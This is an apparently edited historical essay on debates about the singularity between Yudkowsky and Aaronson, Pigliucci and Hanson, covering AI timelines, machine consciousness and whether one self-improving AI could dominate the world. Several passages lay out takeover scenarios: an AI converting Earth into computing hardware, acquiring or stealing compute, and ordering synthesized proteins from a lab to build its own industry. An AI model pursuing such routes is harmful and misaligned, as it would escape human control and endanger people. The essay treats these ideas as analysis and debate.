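His third reason was the division of labor. He did not object to a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, as others might to asteroid collisions, but they were already saying what was worth saying, so he had less need to say it himself.

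The Doomsday Argument made him wary of optimism. If civilizations typically grow exponentially and then destroy themselves, most people live near the end, so nobody should be surprised to find themselves there. For example, if a population doubles every generation until it collapses, the last generation contains just over half of everyone who ever lived.

Finally, he had worked on AI himself. At 12 he tried to write a program that would learn from experience, pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He finished a nice user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he joined a robot soccer team, where he learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He thought the field was making exciting progress but still had an enormous way to go. He complained that both critics and enthusiasts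 assumed a field must be either failing or about to reach its ultimate goal.

Only this last reason is much evidence that the wait would be long, and it rests on one person's impression. The unsolved problems show that nobody could estimate the date, which is as much a reason to doubt a late date as an early one. The division of labor has no bearing on the date. The Doomsday Argument, if it works, makes a good future less likely, but it is consistent with AI destroying civilization next century.

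Yudkowsky had made the main objection in a comment under the essay, writing that Aaronson was confusing "ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He argued that astronomers can rule out a clever shortcut to making a star because they know what it takes to make one out of hydrogen, but that nobody understood intelligence that well. He added that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, found two of the essay's reasons hard to combine. If distant goals usually turn out to be the wrong ones, he argued, people should rarely reach a goal by working toward it for millennia, and he could think of essentially no case where they had. A reader of a post by Hanson about the essay complained that Aaronson had offered no justification for his time scale.

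Apart from his doubts about timing, Aaronson did not believe that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. In the theory of computation, machines above a fairly low threshold can all simulate one another, and differ only in speed and memory. He suggested that minds might be similar, so that humans could understand a superhuman AI's history by playing it in extreme slow motion. This is an objection to Vinge's event horizon, but it is not very reassuring. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do about 27 years' worth of human thinking in a day, and people would not have time to replay it slowly enough to understand it.

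### The complaints about Yudkowsky's certainty

The other half of the conversation was about physics. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as being in a combination of states, yet anyone who measures it finds just one. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky considered this interpretation settled. Aaronson accepted the standard account of why large objects do not visibly behave like quantum particles, but was not sure that it fully explained what people experience.

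Aaronson's post drew 96 comments. The first commenter wrote that Yudkowsky seemed very confident for someone discussing things nobody had ever seen, "be it strong AI or other worlds". Another, Vladimir Levin, called Yudkowsky a "tool" and said he could empathize with the bullies who had surely beaten him up as a child. After Aaronson asked him to avoid insults, Levin apologized and said he was bothered by Yudkowsky's condescension, the air of "isn't it obvious that I'm right", on such speculative subjects.

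Aaronson admitted that this side of Yudkowsky had sometimes bothered him too. But he didn't think that sounding like a know-it-all child was a reason to ignore someone's ideas, an argument people had often used against him. He asked Levin to imagine explaining evolution to someone who rejected it. Levin would probably sound pushy too, and Yudkowsky thought his own views were as well established as evolution.

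That explains Yudkowsky's tone but not his certainty. A biologist who loses patience with a creationist can point to fossils and DNA, but Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence for an intelligence explosion. Aaronson knew this, and said he regarded neither many-worlds nor the singularity as settled. Levin conceded the point about manners but thought Yudkowsky should have noticed that he was talking to an open-minded expert.

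Other commenters attacked Yudkowsky's lack of formal education, and one answered that the self-taught Wright brothers had flown before their academic rivals. The best exchange on AI risk began when a commenter mocked the idea that an ordinary PC might accidentally turn into a monster. Mitchell Porter replied that the worry was instead that someone might deliberately build a very capable AI and give it a harmless-sounding goal, such as optimizing a mathematical function. The AI would do better with more computing power, which it could get by converting the Earth into a computer.

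When asked how it would do that, Porter said he thought people would hand more and more decisions to computers until some AI was intelligent enough to take control of them all. He found this more likely than the fastest version of the story, in which an AI quickly hijacks other machines and invents new technology. He also doubted that an AI built purely for mathematics would start modeling the physical world by itself, and was more worried about systems that people designed to act in it. In his comments, he was more careful about which steps were doubtful than most of the people who complained about Yudkowsky's confidence.

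### The creationist guests and the writers who left

One commenter connected the conversation to a row then breaking out at Bloggingheads.tv, where other contributors were furious that the site had recently hosted creationists. The commenter, who found the singularity hard to take seriously given the state of AI, wondered why Yudkowsky's appearances had not drawn similar objections, since Horgan had called the movement a cult.

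In September 2009, the physicist Sean Carroll, the science writer Carl Zimmer, the astronomer Phil Plait and the biologist PZ Myers announced that they would no longer appear on the site. They objected that it gave creationists a platform with nobody to oppose them. Myers said that softball interviews made crackpots look reasonable.

By that standard, Yudkowsky was a poor target. Horgan, Lanier and Aaronson had each challenged him on camera, though Aaronson did so gently. The claims also differed, because a forecast can be overconfident without denying established science. Creationism contradicts an enormous body of evidence, while Aaronson, who thought the singularity was probably centuries away, had written that it was compatible with all the known laws of physics.

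### The forecasts beside AI in late 2026

Levin suggested that the singularity might be closer than it looked if, within ten years, a car could take him downtown in rush hour and park itself underground, flawlessly every time. No car could do this by 2019. Waymo has since sold driverless rides in several American cities, within areas it has mapped. Anyone relying on Levin's test would have felt reassured just before language models took off. Another commenter would have waited for a device that could track electrical activity throughout a human brain in fine detail, but today's AI did not need one.

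When a commenter asked what computers would still be unable to do in 20 years, Aaronson answered, "Write your comment." Chatbots could do that by the early 2020s. The programmer Bram Cohen said that a general system had never been the right answer in his own work. The leading AI models of 2026 are general systems, and they write most of the code at the companies that make them. Another commenter doubted that existing methods could produce the new concepts needed for mathematics. As late as December 2023, a reader of Aaronson's blog chose an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, as his benchmark. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

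### What Aaronson did next

Aaronson stayed in touch with Yudkowsky's circle. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said he had known the circle's members almost from the beginning, because many of the same people read his blog and theirs. His October 2013 post *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* publicized a visit by Yudkowsky to MIT. A commenter on the post connected Yudkowsky's talk with two draft papers Yudkowsky had co-written, including one on how programs might cooperate by proving things about each other. Four years earlier, a commenter on the diavlog had asked whether Yudkowsky had contributed anything concrete to any field.

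Aaronson changed his mind about how far off AI was during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do. He then spent two years at OpenAI studying how theoretical computer science could help with AI safety. One of his projects was watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI-written text so a detector can recognize it. In July 2023, Aaronson joined Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for another recorded discussion, this time about AI safety.

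By the end of that year, Aaronson was saying plainly that he had been wrong in 2009. In his defense, he pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a key to AI, whereas progress had come from making neural networks bigger, which neither of them foresaw. One reader told him that he had been "wrong for the right reasons" and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. This judgment is too kind to Aaronson and a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose warning that people cannot tell five years from fifty did not depend on there being a key.

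Aaronson criticized himself more harshly than his reader had. He said he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and had used his ignorance as an excuse to assume that things would stay much the same.

Aaronson still did not share Yudkowsky's pessimism. He had put the chance that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity at about 2%, and joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might. He later explained that the 2% covered only the classic scenario of an AI pursuing a goal like making paperclips. He thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely, because he expected AI to play a part in nearly everything.

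## The 2010 dialogue with Massimo Pigliucci on intelligence and consciousness

Aaronson had accepted that machines could outthink people and doubted mainly that it would happen soon. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, doubted that a computer would really be thinking. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on Bloggingheads.tv in 2010, in a conversation titled "The Great Singularity Debate". MIRI later announced the transcript as a discussion of the intelligence explosion, but in its index of transcripts it more accurately describes the conversation as being "on consciousness and uploading".

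Pigliucci has doctorates in evolutionary biology and philosophy and studies the nature of pseudoscience, according to Singularity Weblog's *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci*. He had already criticized transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits, on his blog and in an earlier Bloggingheads conversation. In a 2009 post on the blog, Rationally Speaking, he also attacked a talk on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. He wrote that intelligence and consciousness both result from the activity of a physical brain. He argued that computing power and speed were not the problem, because machines already had far more of both than the human mind and were nowhere near intelligent. Yudkowsky, who thought AI was a software problem, could have agreed.

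### From intelligence to consciousness

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing the three senses of "singularity", and the two then discussed what it would take for a machine to be intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that a program has what people mean by intelligence if it can solve problems across a broad enough range of areas. Pigliucci thought that such a program might only be simulating intelligence.

He soon moved on to consciousness. Humans are the clearest known example of intelligence, and they are also conscious. Nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness, so he saw no reason to assume that a computer imitating the brain would have it.

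Intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense is an ability, while consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. One LessWrong reader pointed out that anyone can test intelligence by setting problems, but that a test for consciousness would need a theory of consciousness, which nobody had. The same reader thought that the presence of both in humans was a weak reason for treating them together in machines. Arithmetic supports this view, because everything that could add was also conscious until people built mechanical calculators, which could add but, as far as anyone can tell, felt nothing.

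### Simulated sugar and simulated sums

Pigliucci's main argument was an analogy with photosynthesis, in which plants use sunlight to make sugar. Scientists understand the chemistry well and can simulate it on a computer, but, he said, "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar". Making sugar requires particular chemicals that react in particular ways, and copying the logical structure of the process does not supply them. He thought the same might be true of a mind.

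*Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), a post by the blogger Disagreeable Me, includes an edited version of this passage of the conversation. Disagreeable Me thought computers could be conscious and was tired of hearing consciousness compared to photosynthesis. The post likens the analogy to older jokes by the philosopher John Searle and others that nobody calls the fire department about a simulated fire.

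Yudkowsky replied that a mind is more like arithmetic, where the simulation is as good as the real thing. If a program simulates every circuit of a pocket calculator as it adds 17 and 25, it gets 42, just as a real calculator does. Likewise, if a program simulates a dispatcher working out a delivery route, real drivers can follow the route. A simulated leaf doesn't produce the substance a real leaf makes, but a simulated calculator or dispatcher can produce the same information as a real one.

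Disagreeable Me defended this reply with the example of a novel, which can be a paperback, an audiobook or an e-book without losing anything essential. When the blogger put the point to him, Pigliucci was astonished, as though he had been told that brains don't produce chemicals. The blogger answered that the chemicals matter to thinking only for their role in processing information, which electronic parts could fill instead.

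Yudkowsky's reply succeeds for intelligence, and AI risk requires only intelligence and goals. A dangerous AI has to work out how to achieve its goals, and people or machines have to carry out the plan. Simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar, but a program that can work out how to run a sugar refinery, and is connected to its pumps and valves, can produce tons of it. The program would not need to feel anything to produce real sugar or a real weapon.

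A commenter on the blogger's post, Richard, noticed that this leaves biology with little relevance to the singularity. If a computer can behave just as a human brain does, he wrote, it can do what human brains do, including developing AI. He could not tell whether Pigliucci accepted that a computer can behave that way, because Pigliucci seemed to deny it and then to agree. The blogger thought Pigliucci was agnostic.

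### Why the analogy may still work for consciousness

Yudkowsky also applied the arithmetic comparison to consciousness, where it is much weaker. One LessWrong reader called this "entirely begging the question", because the two men were arguing about whether consciousness is like math or like photosynthesis. Another reader, who had just summarized Yudkowsky's reply, agreed but still thought math was the better comparison. This reader argued that if consciousness is how an intelligent algorithm feels from the inside, the material that runs the algorithm should make no difference. That view is reasonable, but it assumes most of what Pigliucci disputed.

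In the comments, Disagreeable Me tried to argue that a simulated brain would be conscious without assuming it. He started from the premise that physical laws are computable, at least approximately. A computer could then in principle simulate a brain, and the simulation would behave as the brain does. A biological computer would therefore have been enough to control the body, and evolution would have had no need to produce consciousness if it were something extra. He concluded that consciousness probably comes with the computation. A commenter called BazookaJoe objected that evolution produces plenty of side effects, and that a smart brain might be easier to build with consciousness than without it. He agreed that a simulated brain would be conscious but thought this argument did not show it. He said he would stop at the step where the simulation behaves like the brain, which is also as far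 as an argument for AI risk needs to go.

So Pigliucci's analogy shows that good performance does not prove a computer is conscious, though it leaves open whether one could be. Whether a computer is conscious matters for how people should treat machines, and for anyone thinking of uploading, because a person would not survive as a copy that behaved perfectly but experienced nothing. Philosophers still use the analogy to make this narrower point about performance. In January 2026, *Does consciousness require more than computation*, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, answered its own title with "Yes, of course it does" and illustrated this with the absence of sugar from simulated photosynthesis.

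### Carbon and silicon

Pigliucci also suggested that the brain's material might matter, which surprised several LessWrong readers. One was startled to hear that intelligence or consciousness might require carbon atoms.

A year later, in the comments on the blog post *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Pigliucci (2011) explained his view by comparing the question to whether life could exist without carbon. He wrote that silicon has a much more limited chemistry than carbon. This does not rule out silicon-based life, but it means that nobody should take the possibility for granted.

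A LessWrong reader tried to make a better case for carbon than Pigliucci had. Quantum computers cannot solve anything that ordinary computers could never solve, but they can do some calculations much faster. The reader suggested that organic molecules might also allow some undiscovered form of fast computation, in which case silicon minds would be possible but hopelessly slow. The reader called this case feeble but "not a totally ridiculous one", and noted that the brain looks like an ordinary neural network. Someone else replied that a big enough computer made of any material could still simulate Pigliucci in principle.

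Of these arguments, only the one about speed would have given a reason to doubt AI risk, because an AI too slow to keep up with people would not be very dangerous. That argument has proved wrong, since neural networks on silicon chips now write software and prove theorems, often faster than people can. This does not affect Pigliucci's version, in which chemistry matters to whether anything is conscious.

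### Whether an AI would change its own goals

The two men came closest to discussing AI risk when they talked about goals. One LessWrong reader wrote that Pigliucci imagined an AI looking at its goals from outside itself and spontaneously deciding to change them. The reader considered this a common mistake.

Yudkowsky's usual objection, which he illustrated with Gandhi and the pill, was that an AI would judge any new goal by its present one and so reject it. This argument assumes that the AI has one clear goal and pursues it consistently, which people often do not. Someone torn between a career and a family may never have ranked them, and can come to want something different by thinking it over. An AI with similarly untidy goals might change too, so Pigliucci's suggestion was less naive than it may sound. But an AI that revises its goals could as easily end up with worse ones, and Pigliucci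 would also have to explain why thinking should lead a machine toward goals that are good for people.

Pigliucci's later account of morality makes that harder to explain. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a response to an essay by Yudkowsky, Pigliucci (2013) agreed that ethics involves a good deal of logic but argued that logic needs assumptions to start from. Neither logic nor physics can show that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He thought the missing assumptions come from biology, particularly the needs of conscious social animals. He was writing about human ethics, not AI. But if he was right, an AI without that biology could reason flawlessly and still see nothing wrong with turning everything into paperclips, as Yudkowsky had warned.

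### How listeners judged the exchange

Some LessWrong readers learned of the conversation from a thread asking whether Yudkowsky was alive and well. He had not posted on the site for a month and was writing a book and Harry Potter fan fiction. The reader who mentioned the conversation in the thread was pleased that LessWrong's community was making contact with older groups of skeptics and humanists, and thought Pigliucci had clearly enjoyed himself.

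Most of the others were frustrated. One found it too painful to watch a professor with several doctorates make "an utterly confused impression". Another thought Pigliucci kept shifting from doubting that a computer could have a *human* mind to doubting that it could be intelligent at all, although hardly anyone expected an AI to be exactly like a person.

One reader found the conversation entertaining but thought Pigliucci and Yudkowsky were "talking past each other". In the reader's view, Pigliucci kept repeating the photosynthesis analogy, which makes sense for consciousness, Yudkowsky kept explaining why it makes no sense for intelligence, and "then they'd just go in circles". The reader wished Yudkowsky had been stricter about forcing Pigliucci to separate intelligence from consciousness. The reader was also unsure whether Yudkowsky was right about consciousness, and thought it arrogant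 to make definite claims about something nobody understood.

The dialogue went wrong when Yudkowsky offered his performance test and Pigliucci answered that the machine might only be simulating. Yudkowsky could have asked him to suppose that the machine felt nothing, and asked whether it could still outplan and harm people. Pigliucci could have answered without giving up any of his views. Instead, Yudkowsky defended the idea that computers could be conscious, which his warning did not require, and they spent the hour on the part of the subject where he had the least evidence.

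Pigliucci's readers were still arguing about the dialogue in April 2011. When he remarked in the comments on his Kurzweil post that he "wasn't impressed" by Yudkowsky, a commenter, Ian Pollock, told him that he had won on rhetoric but had hardly engaged with Yudkowsky's position. Another, Nick Barrowman, felt that Yudkowsky was the one who didn't get it. Pigliucci joked that he had at least "trumped Yudkowsky rhetorically" and denied that his own argument was incoherent.

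Pollock then conceded that Yudkowsky had not explained himself well either. He called the exchange a game of "burden-of-proof hot potato" and complained that they had barely discussed the singularity, which he wanted to see someone criticize well. He proposed a rematch in which they would first agree on a rough definition of intelligence. Pigliucci would also grant, for the sake of argument, functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Yudkowsky did not need that concession, since a machine can be dangerous whether or not functionalism is true.

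The 2010 conversation did little to test the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky showed that the photosynthesis analogy fails as an argument against machine intelligence, but Pigliucci did not challenge the claim that an AI could improve itself rapidly.

### What Pigliucci wrote afterwards

Pigliucci came closer to challenging it in those 2011 comments. His post attacked Kurzweil, and several readers told him that he had picked the easiest target and should take on Yudkowsky's version. He answered that all three versions of the singularity "seem nuts to me". He accepted Pollock's point about definitions but used it against his opponents, writing that they assumed intelligence is one kind of thing, is entirely a matter of computation, and can be measured on a fairly simple scale.

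The objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities is better than the one about photosynthesis. Yudkowsky's picture of each improvement leading to a bigger one treats intelligence as a quantity that can keep growing. If it is really a bundle, an AI might get much better at writing code but no better at choosing which experiments to run, and its progress would stall on whatever it did worst. Another commenter, AlexSL, argued that science and engineering have to wait for experiments and prototypes however fast the scientists think, and that a self-improving AI would have to build and test each new version of itself. Both objections are reasons to expect a slower takeoff, but they don't rule out a dangerous AI, which would need to surpass people only at the abilities that matter for achieving its goals.

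Pigliucci also expected self-improvement to hit limits eventually. That is probably true, but it is reassuring only if the limits are near the human level. His favorite argument, which he half-jokingly named the "Pigliucci paradox", adapted the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen intelligent aliens if the galaxy is full of them. Pigliucci asked why, if a singularity is so easy to reach, one has not already started somewhere else and spread through the universe. One reader replied that this refutes the singularity no more than Fermi's question refutes aliens. If civilizations able to build AI are very rare, nobody should expect to see the results of one, and their absence is little evidence about what would happen on Earth.

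Pigliucci wrote most about uploading, where consciousness really is the issue. Critics had called his insistence on biology a form of dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the physical body. In his 2013 post, he returned the charge, describing belief in uploading as "crypto-dualism" because it treats the mind as software that can leave the brain.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) took the idea seriously because he thought people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run. They could do this by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it into a computer. Pigliucci replied in the next chapter of the same book. In 2011, he had already told a reader about his objection to a similar procedure, in which a machine destroys a traveler's body and assembles an exact copy elsewhere. He said it sounded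 to him like "suicide followed by the creation of a copy of me" and that he would keep using the spaceship.

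## The 2011 debate with Robin Hanson at Jane Street and its audience vote

On 29 June 2011, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They debated whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world. Hanson, who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, doubted it, although he thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. He directly addressed the claim that an AI could improve itself rapidly, which Pigliucci had barely discussed. The audience voted at the start and again near the end.

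### The motion and the recordings

The event was private, and the speakers began by trying to remember the wording of the motion. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a LessWrong thread that quotes Hanson's announcement, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first farmers and the first industrialists did of theirs. Britain, for example, industrialized first and grew rich, but other countries copied its methods. Yudkowsky argued that whoever built the first self-improving AI, or the AI itself, would end up with a far larger share. Hanson argued against the motion, which did not address whether AI would harm anyone.

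Hanson linked to a crude audio recording on his blog, and a better video was online by mid-July. In 2013 MIRI published a transcript in a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, along with the two men's 2008 blog posts arguing the same question. The book is more than 700 pages long and also contains a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky.

### How one AI could pull ahead

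Yudkowsky first asked who knew the difference between Kurzweil's singularity and the Singularity Institute's. Few people raised their hands, so he explained it. He then described a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team makes a few discoveries about intelligence, combines them with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

This is plausible only if a few discoveries are enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of which he considered junk, and that its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain's design could not be very complicated. He guessed that researchers still needed about ten insights as big as computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, but admitted that this was more an intuition than a calculation.

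Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains have almost the same areas. The two lines separated only about five million years ago, which he thought was too little time for much new machinery to evolve, yet no chimpanzee does science. He concluded that a small change in design can make an enormous difference in ability, and compared this to dialing his phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not reach 90% of him.

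Yudkowsky thought the first AI to cross such a threshold would have several advantages over people. It could read and change its own code, test which ways of thinking worked best, and buy or steal more computing power. It could also be much faster, since a computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky added that it would get through all the time since Socrates in about eight hours. The correct figure is about 21 hours, which still supports his point, but nobody corrected him, and a listener later repeated the eight-hour figure on LessWrong.

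A man in the audience objected that thinking fast would not be enough. An AI that wanted all the money in the world would have to deal with exchanges at their speed, and one that wanted to conquer the world would have to build tank factories. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One alien says human intelligence is harmless because the brain has no control over ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so humans can't grow new limbs or spit venom. But humans built factories. He argued that an AI that understood how proteins fold could likewise find another route, by emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receiving the proteins within 72 hours. At a million times human speed, it could do more than 8,000 years' worth of thinking while it waited.

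Yudkowsky did not explain how the AI would get from a package of proteins to an industry of its own. Hanson had objected in 2008 that such an AI would have to know how to turn a few proteins into something more powerful than the rest of the world's industry, but he did not raise this objection at Jane Street. Instead, he agreed that a box with as much mental capacity as human civilization could do a great deal, and asked how the box would get that capacity.

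### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson compared the basement team to a James Bond villain, or to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a handful of helpers. He said that innovation actually comes from many people making many small improvements, and that a group working alone falls behind.

Hanson found three events in history that suddenly and greatly sped up growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. The first farmers did less well, because about half of the later farming population came from locals who copied and interbred with them. The first industrial regions gained even less, because they needed trading partners and others could copy them. First movers' advantages had therefore shrunk as people got better at sharing what they knew, and he expected this to continue.

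The main disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many particular things it knows and can do. He said that New York has badly placed roads and subways, but few people would move to a better-designed city built in the desert, because New York's value comes from everything already in it. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a single machine with a function.

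Hanson's best example from AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. It eventually stopped improving, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He then started Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts entered by hand. Yudkowsky said that after about fifteen years Cyc still did not work as well as Eurisko. Hanson answered that Cyc might not yet have enough facts, which is a weak defense because it would excuse almost any failure.

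The development of language models has since supported both men's views in part. The models learn by reading enormous amounts of text, much as Yudkowsky said an AI could, without anyone entering facts by hand. But they need all that text and a great deal of hardware, and several rival companies have built models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. This evidence doesn't show what will happen once AIs do most AI research, which is the situation the motion was about.

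Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether organizations can keep their ideas secret. Hanson said that ideas leak when employees change jobs, and that companies accept this when they locate in Silicon Valley because they learn from other companies' leaks. Yudkowsky asked whether any three leading trading firms shared their innovations with one another but not with outsiders, and nobody named any. He pointed to the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, as proof that an organization willing to pay for secrecy can have it. He also joked that his institute planned to keep its best insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

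Both men relied on cases that differ from AI in an important way. People did the inventing in all of Hanson's examples, so the examples cannot show how fast ideas would spread if a machine invented much faster than people could follow. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the rise of humans, but Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees had no way to copy human genes, whereas a rival team can copy code. Hanson also suggested that chimpanzees are held back mainly because they won't take orders. Yudkowsky asked whether tame ones would make good scientists, and Hanson replied only that many laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence.

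### What the audience's questions settled

One questioner asked Hanson whether someone who brought back a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the world. Hanson had no doubt that they could. When Yudkowsky held up a cell phone and asked about an object that size, Hanson said "Probably". So the two agreed about how powerful future technology could be, but disagreed about whether one group would have it first.

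Hanson then described a case in which one team might get far ahead. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, or uploaded human brains. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but one that works is as capable as a person, and its owner can copy it. If computing were cheap by then, the first team could run many fast copies before anyone caught up. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive. Even so, he conceded more than he had in 2008, when he wrote that it was hard to see how the leader in emulation could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

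A LessWrong reader tried to turn the concession against him. The reader imagined AI improving gradually and publicly until everyone has machines as clever as chimpanzees. If the step from there to human level is small, one group could take it in secret and would then be the only one with cheap human-level minds. This argument works only if Yudkowsky was right that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is a small change in design.

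Another questioner asked whether a single winner becomes more likely if AI rises quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Both men said yes, if everything else moves at the same speed. The outcome then depends on how long the rise takes compared with how long ideas take to leak. If rivals need six months to copy an advance, a leader who completes the rise in a week will have won before they can copy it, but one who needs five years will have been copied many times.

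### What the debate left out from 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had written most of their earlier exchange on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. A LessWrong user said that reading it had taken at least 20 hours.

In the written exchange, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. At Jane Street, Hanson agreed that somebody should be working on the problem. He gave no figure there, only "a small chance that's worth looking into", so listeners could not tell how far apart the two men's estimates were.

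The debate also left out the mathematics. In 2008 Yudkowsky had compared ordinary progress to y = f(t), where ability, y, depends only on how much time, t, has passed. For an AI that improves itself, he proposed dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of improvement depends on how much ability it already has. Sotala illustrates the difference with a bond investor, who receives a steady amount by spending the interest every year but gets exponential growth by reinvesting it. Hanson replied that economies already have dozens of things that speed one another up, and that together they usually produce steady exponential growth. He wrote that anyone who picks two of them and ignores diminishing returns can make the equations accelerate to infinity. Hanson was right that the form of the equation proves little, because the outcome depends on f, which nobody had measured.

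In 2008 Hanson had also tested the argument on an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves its tools, uses them to make better tools, and plans to emerge from seclusion and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that invented the computer mouse and set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing, but his team never became radically productive, and he lost most of his funding. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had improved only a small part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. Engelbart could make typing easier but could not improve the brains that did the thinking, Yudkowsky argued, whereas an AI could improve its own thinking. The Jane Street audience did not hear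 this explanation, which is Yudkowsky's clearest account of why self-improving AI might differ from earlier technology.

The speed of the takeover was also vaguer on stage than in their earlier exchange. Hanson had estimated then that an AI would need to become more than 10^20 times as capable in about a week to go from unimportant to dominant. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong, and that he expected some years of ordinary development before the sudden takeoff. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

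The most important omission was AI risk. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that even if no single AI got ahead of the others, AIs as a group might leave humans behind and might then find it worthwhile to get rid of them. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. The two had also argued about Friendly AI, with Hanson warning that other people would regard an attempt to build a world-controlling AI as an act of war, however kind its makers said it would be.

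At Jane Street, Yudkowsky mentioned the danger to humans from many AIs only in his closing statement, after the audience had voted. A listener could agree with everything Hanson said about the motion and still have good reason to worry about AI.

### Replies after the debate

On LessWrong, one listener found Hanson "hugely more effective" and wondered whether this was because he summarized Yudkowsky's points before answering them. Another noticed that Hanson was much louder in the recording, probably because of the microphone's position. Someone who asked for a written summary of Yudkowsky's position to compare with Hanson's got a link to a 2008 post in reply.

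Hanson gave a better answer on speed in his written summary than he had on stage. He wrote that fast chips and editable code are available to every team working on AI, so they can't explain why one team would beat the others. A commenter called Patri objected that the first team with a smarter-than-human AI would have better help than its rivals. He suggested that if the world's computing power grows by 59% a year, that team's might grow by 69%. At those rates, the team's computing power would grow less than twice as much as the world's over ten years, although Patri expected the team's growth rate to rise as its AI improved. Hanson replied that Patri had assumed what he needed to prove, because a team that alone has such an AI already has an enormous lead.

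When the book came out, the economist Bryan Caplan took Hanson's side conditionally, agreeing on Econlib (2013) that if superintelligence arrived at all, it would arrive gradually and in many places. He was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Caplan argued that very intelligent people don't make themselves more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living. Commenters answered that people cannot rewrite their own brains as an AI could rewrite its code. Like Pigliucci, Caplan expected self-improvement to level off eventually, but an AI could still be dangerous if that happened far above the human level.

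### The vote

Before the debate, audience members wrote their names and positions on yellow sheets and kept colored sheets for the second vote. The moderator collected the colored sheets while the audience was still asking questions. Hanson had also debated Caplan before an audience that voted twice, and he reported both results in his announcement.

| Hanson's opponent | Vote | For opponent | For Hanson | Total | Hanson's share |
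|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Before | 45 | 40 | 85 | 47.1% |
| Yudkowsky | After | 32 | 33 | 65 | 50.8% |
| Caplan | Before | 42 | 10 | 52 | 19.2% |
| Caplan | After | 25 | 20 | 45 | 44.4% |

The moderator called the Jane Street tally "highly unscientific" and declared that Hanson's side had won. Hanson lost 7 votes during the debate, but his share rose because Yudkowsky lost 13. If those 20 people became undecided, left early or never handed in their second sheets, and nobody else changed their mind, the result would be 33 for Hanson and 32 for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's larger loss is not surprising either, because he would have lost 13 or more votes about one time in six if 20 of the original 85 voters had dropped out at random.

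The same totals are also consistent with a great deal of persuasion. For example, ten of Yudkowsky's supporters may have switched to Hanson and three become undecided, while 17 of Hanson's became undecided. Checking this would require each person's two votes, but only the totals are public. The moderator did say that many more people were undecided than before, and Hanson told them, "You should be undecided."

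The Caplan vote is much better evidence that Hanson changed minds. His count doubled from 10 to 20, which departures can't explain, so at least ten people who voted for him at the end had not done so at the beginning. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* doubted both results because so many voters had disappeared, and wrote that 17 had dropped out of the Caplan debate. Someone pointed out in reply that the total fell by only 7. The commenter may have mistaken the drop in Caplan's own count, which was 17, for the drop in the total.

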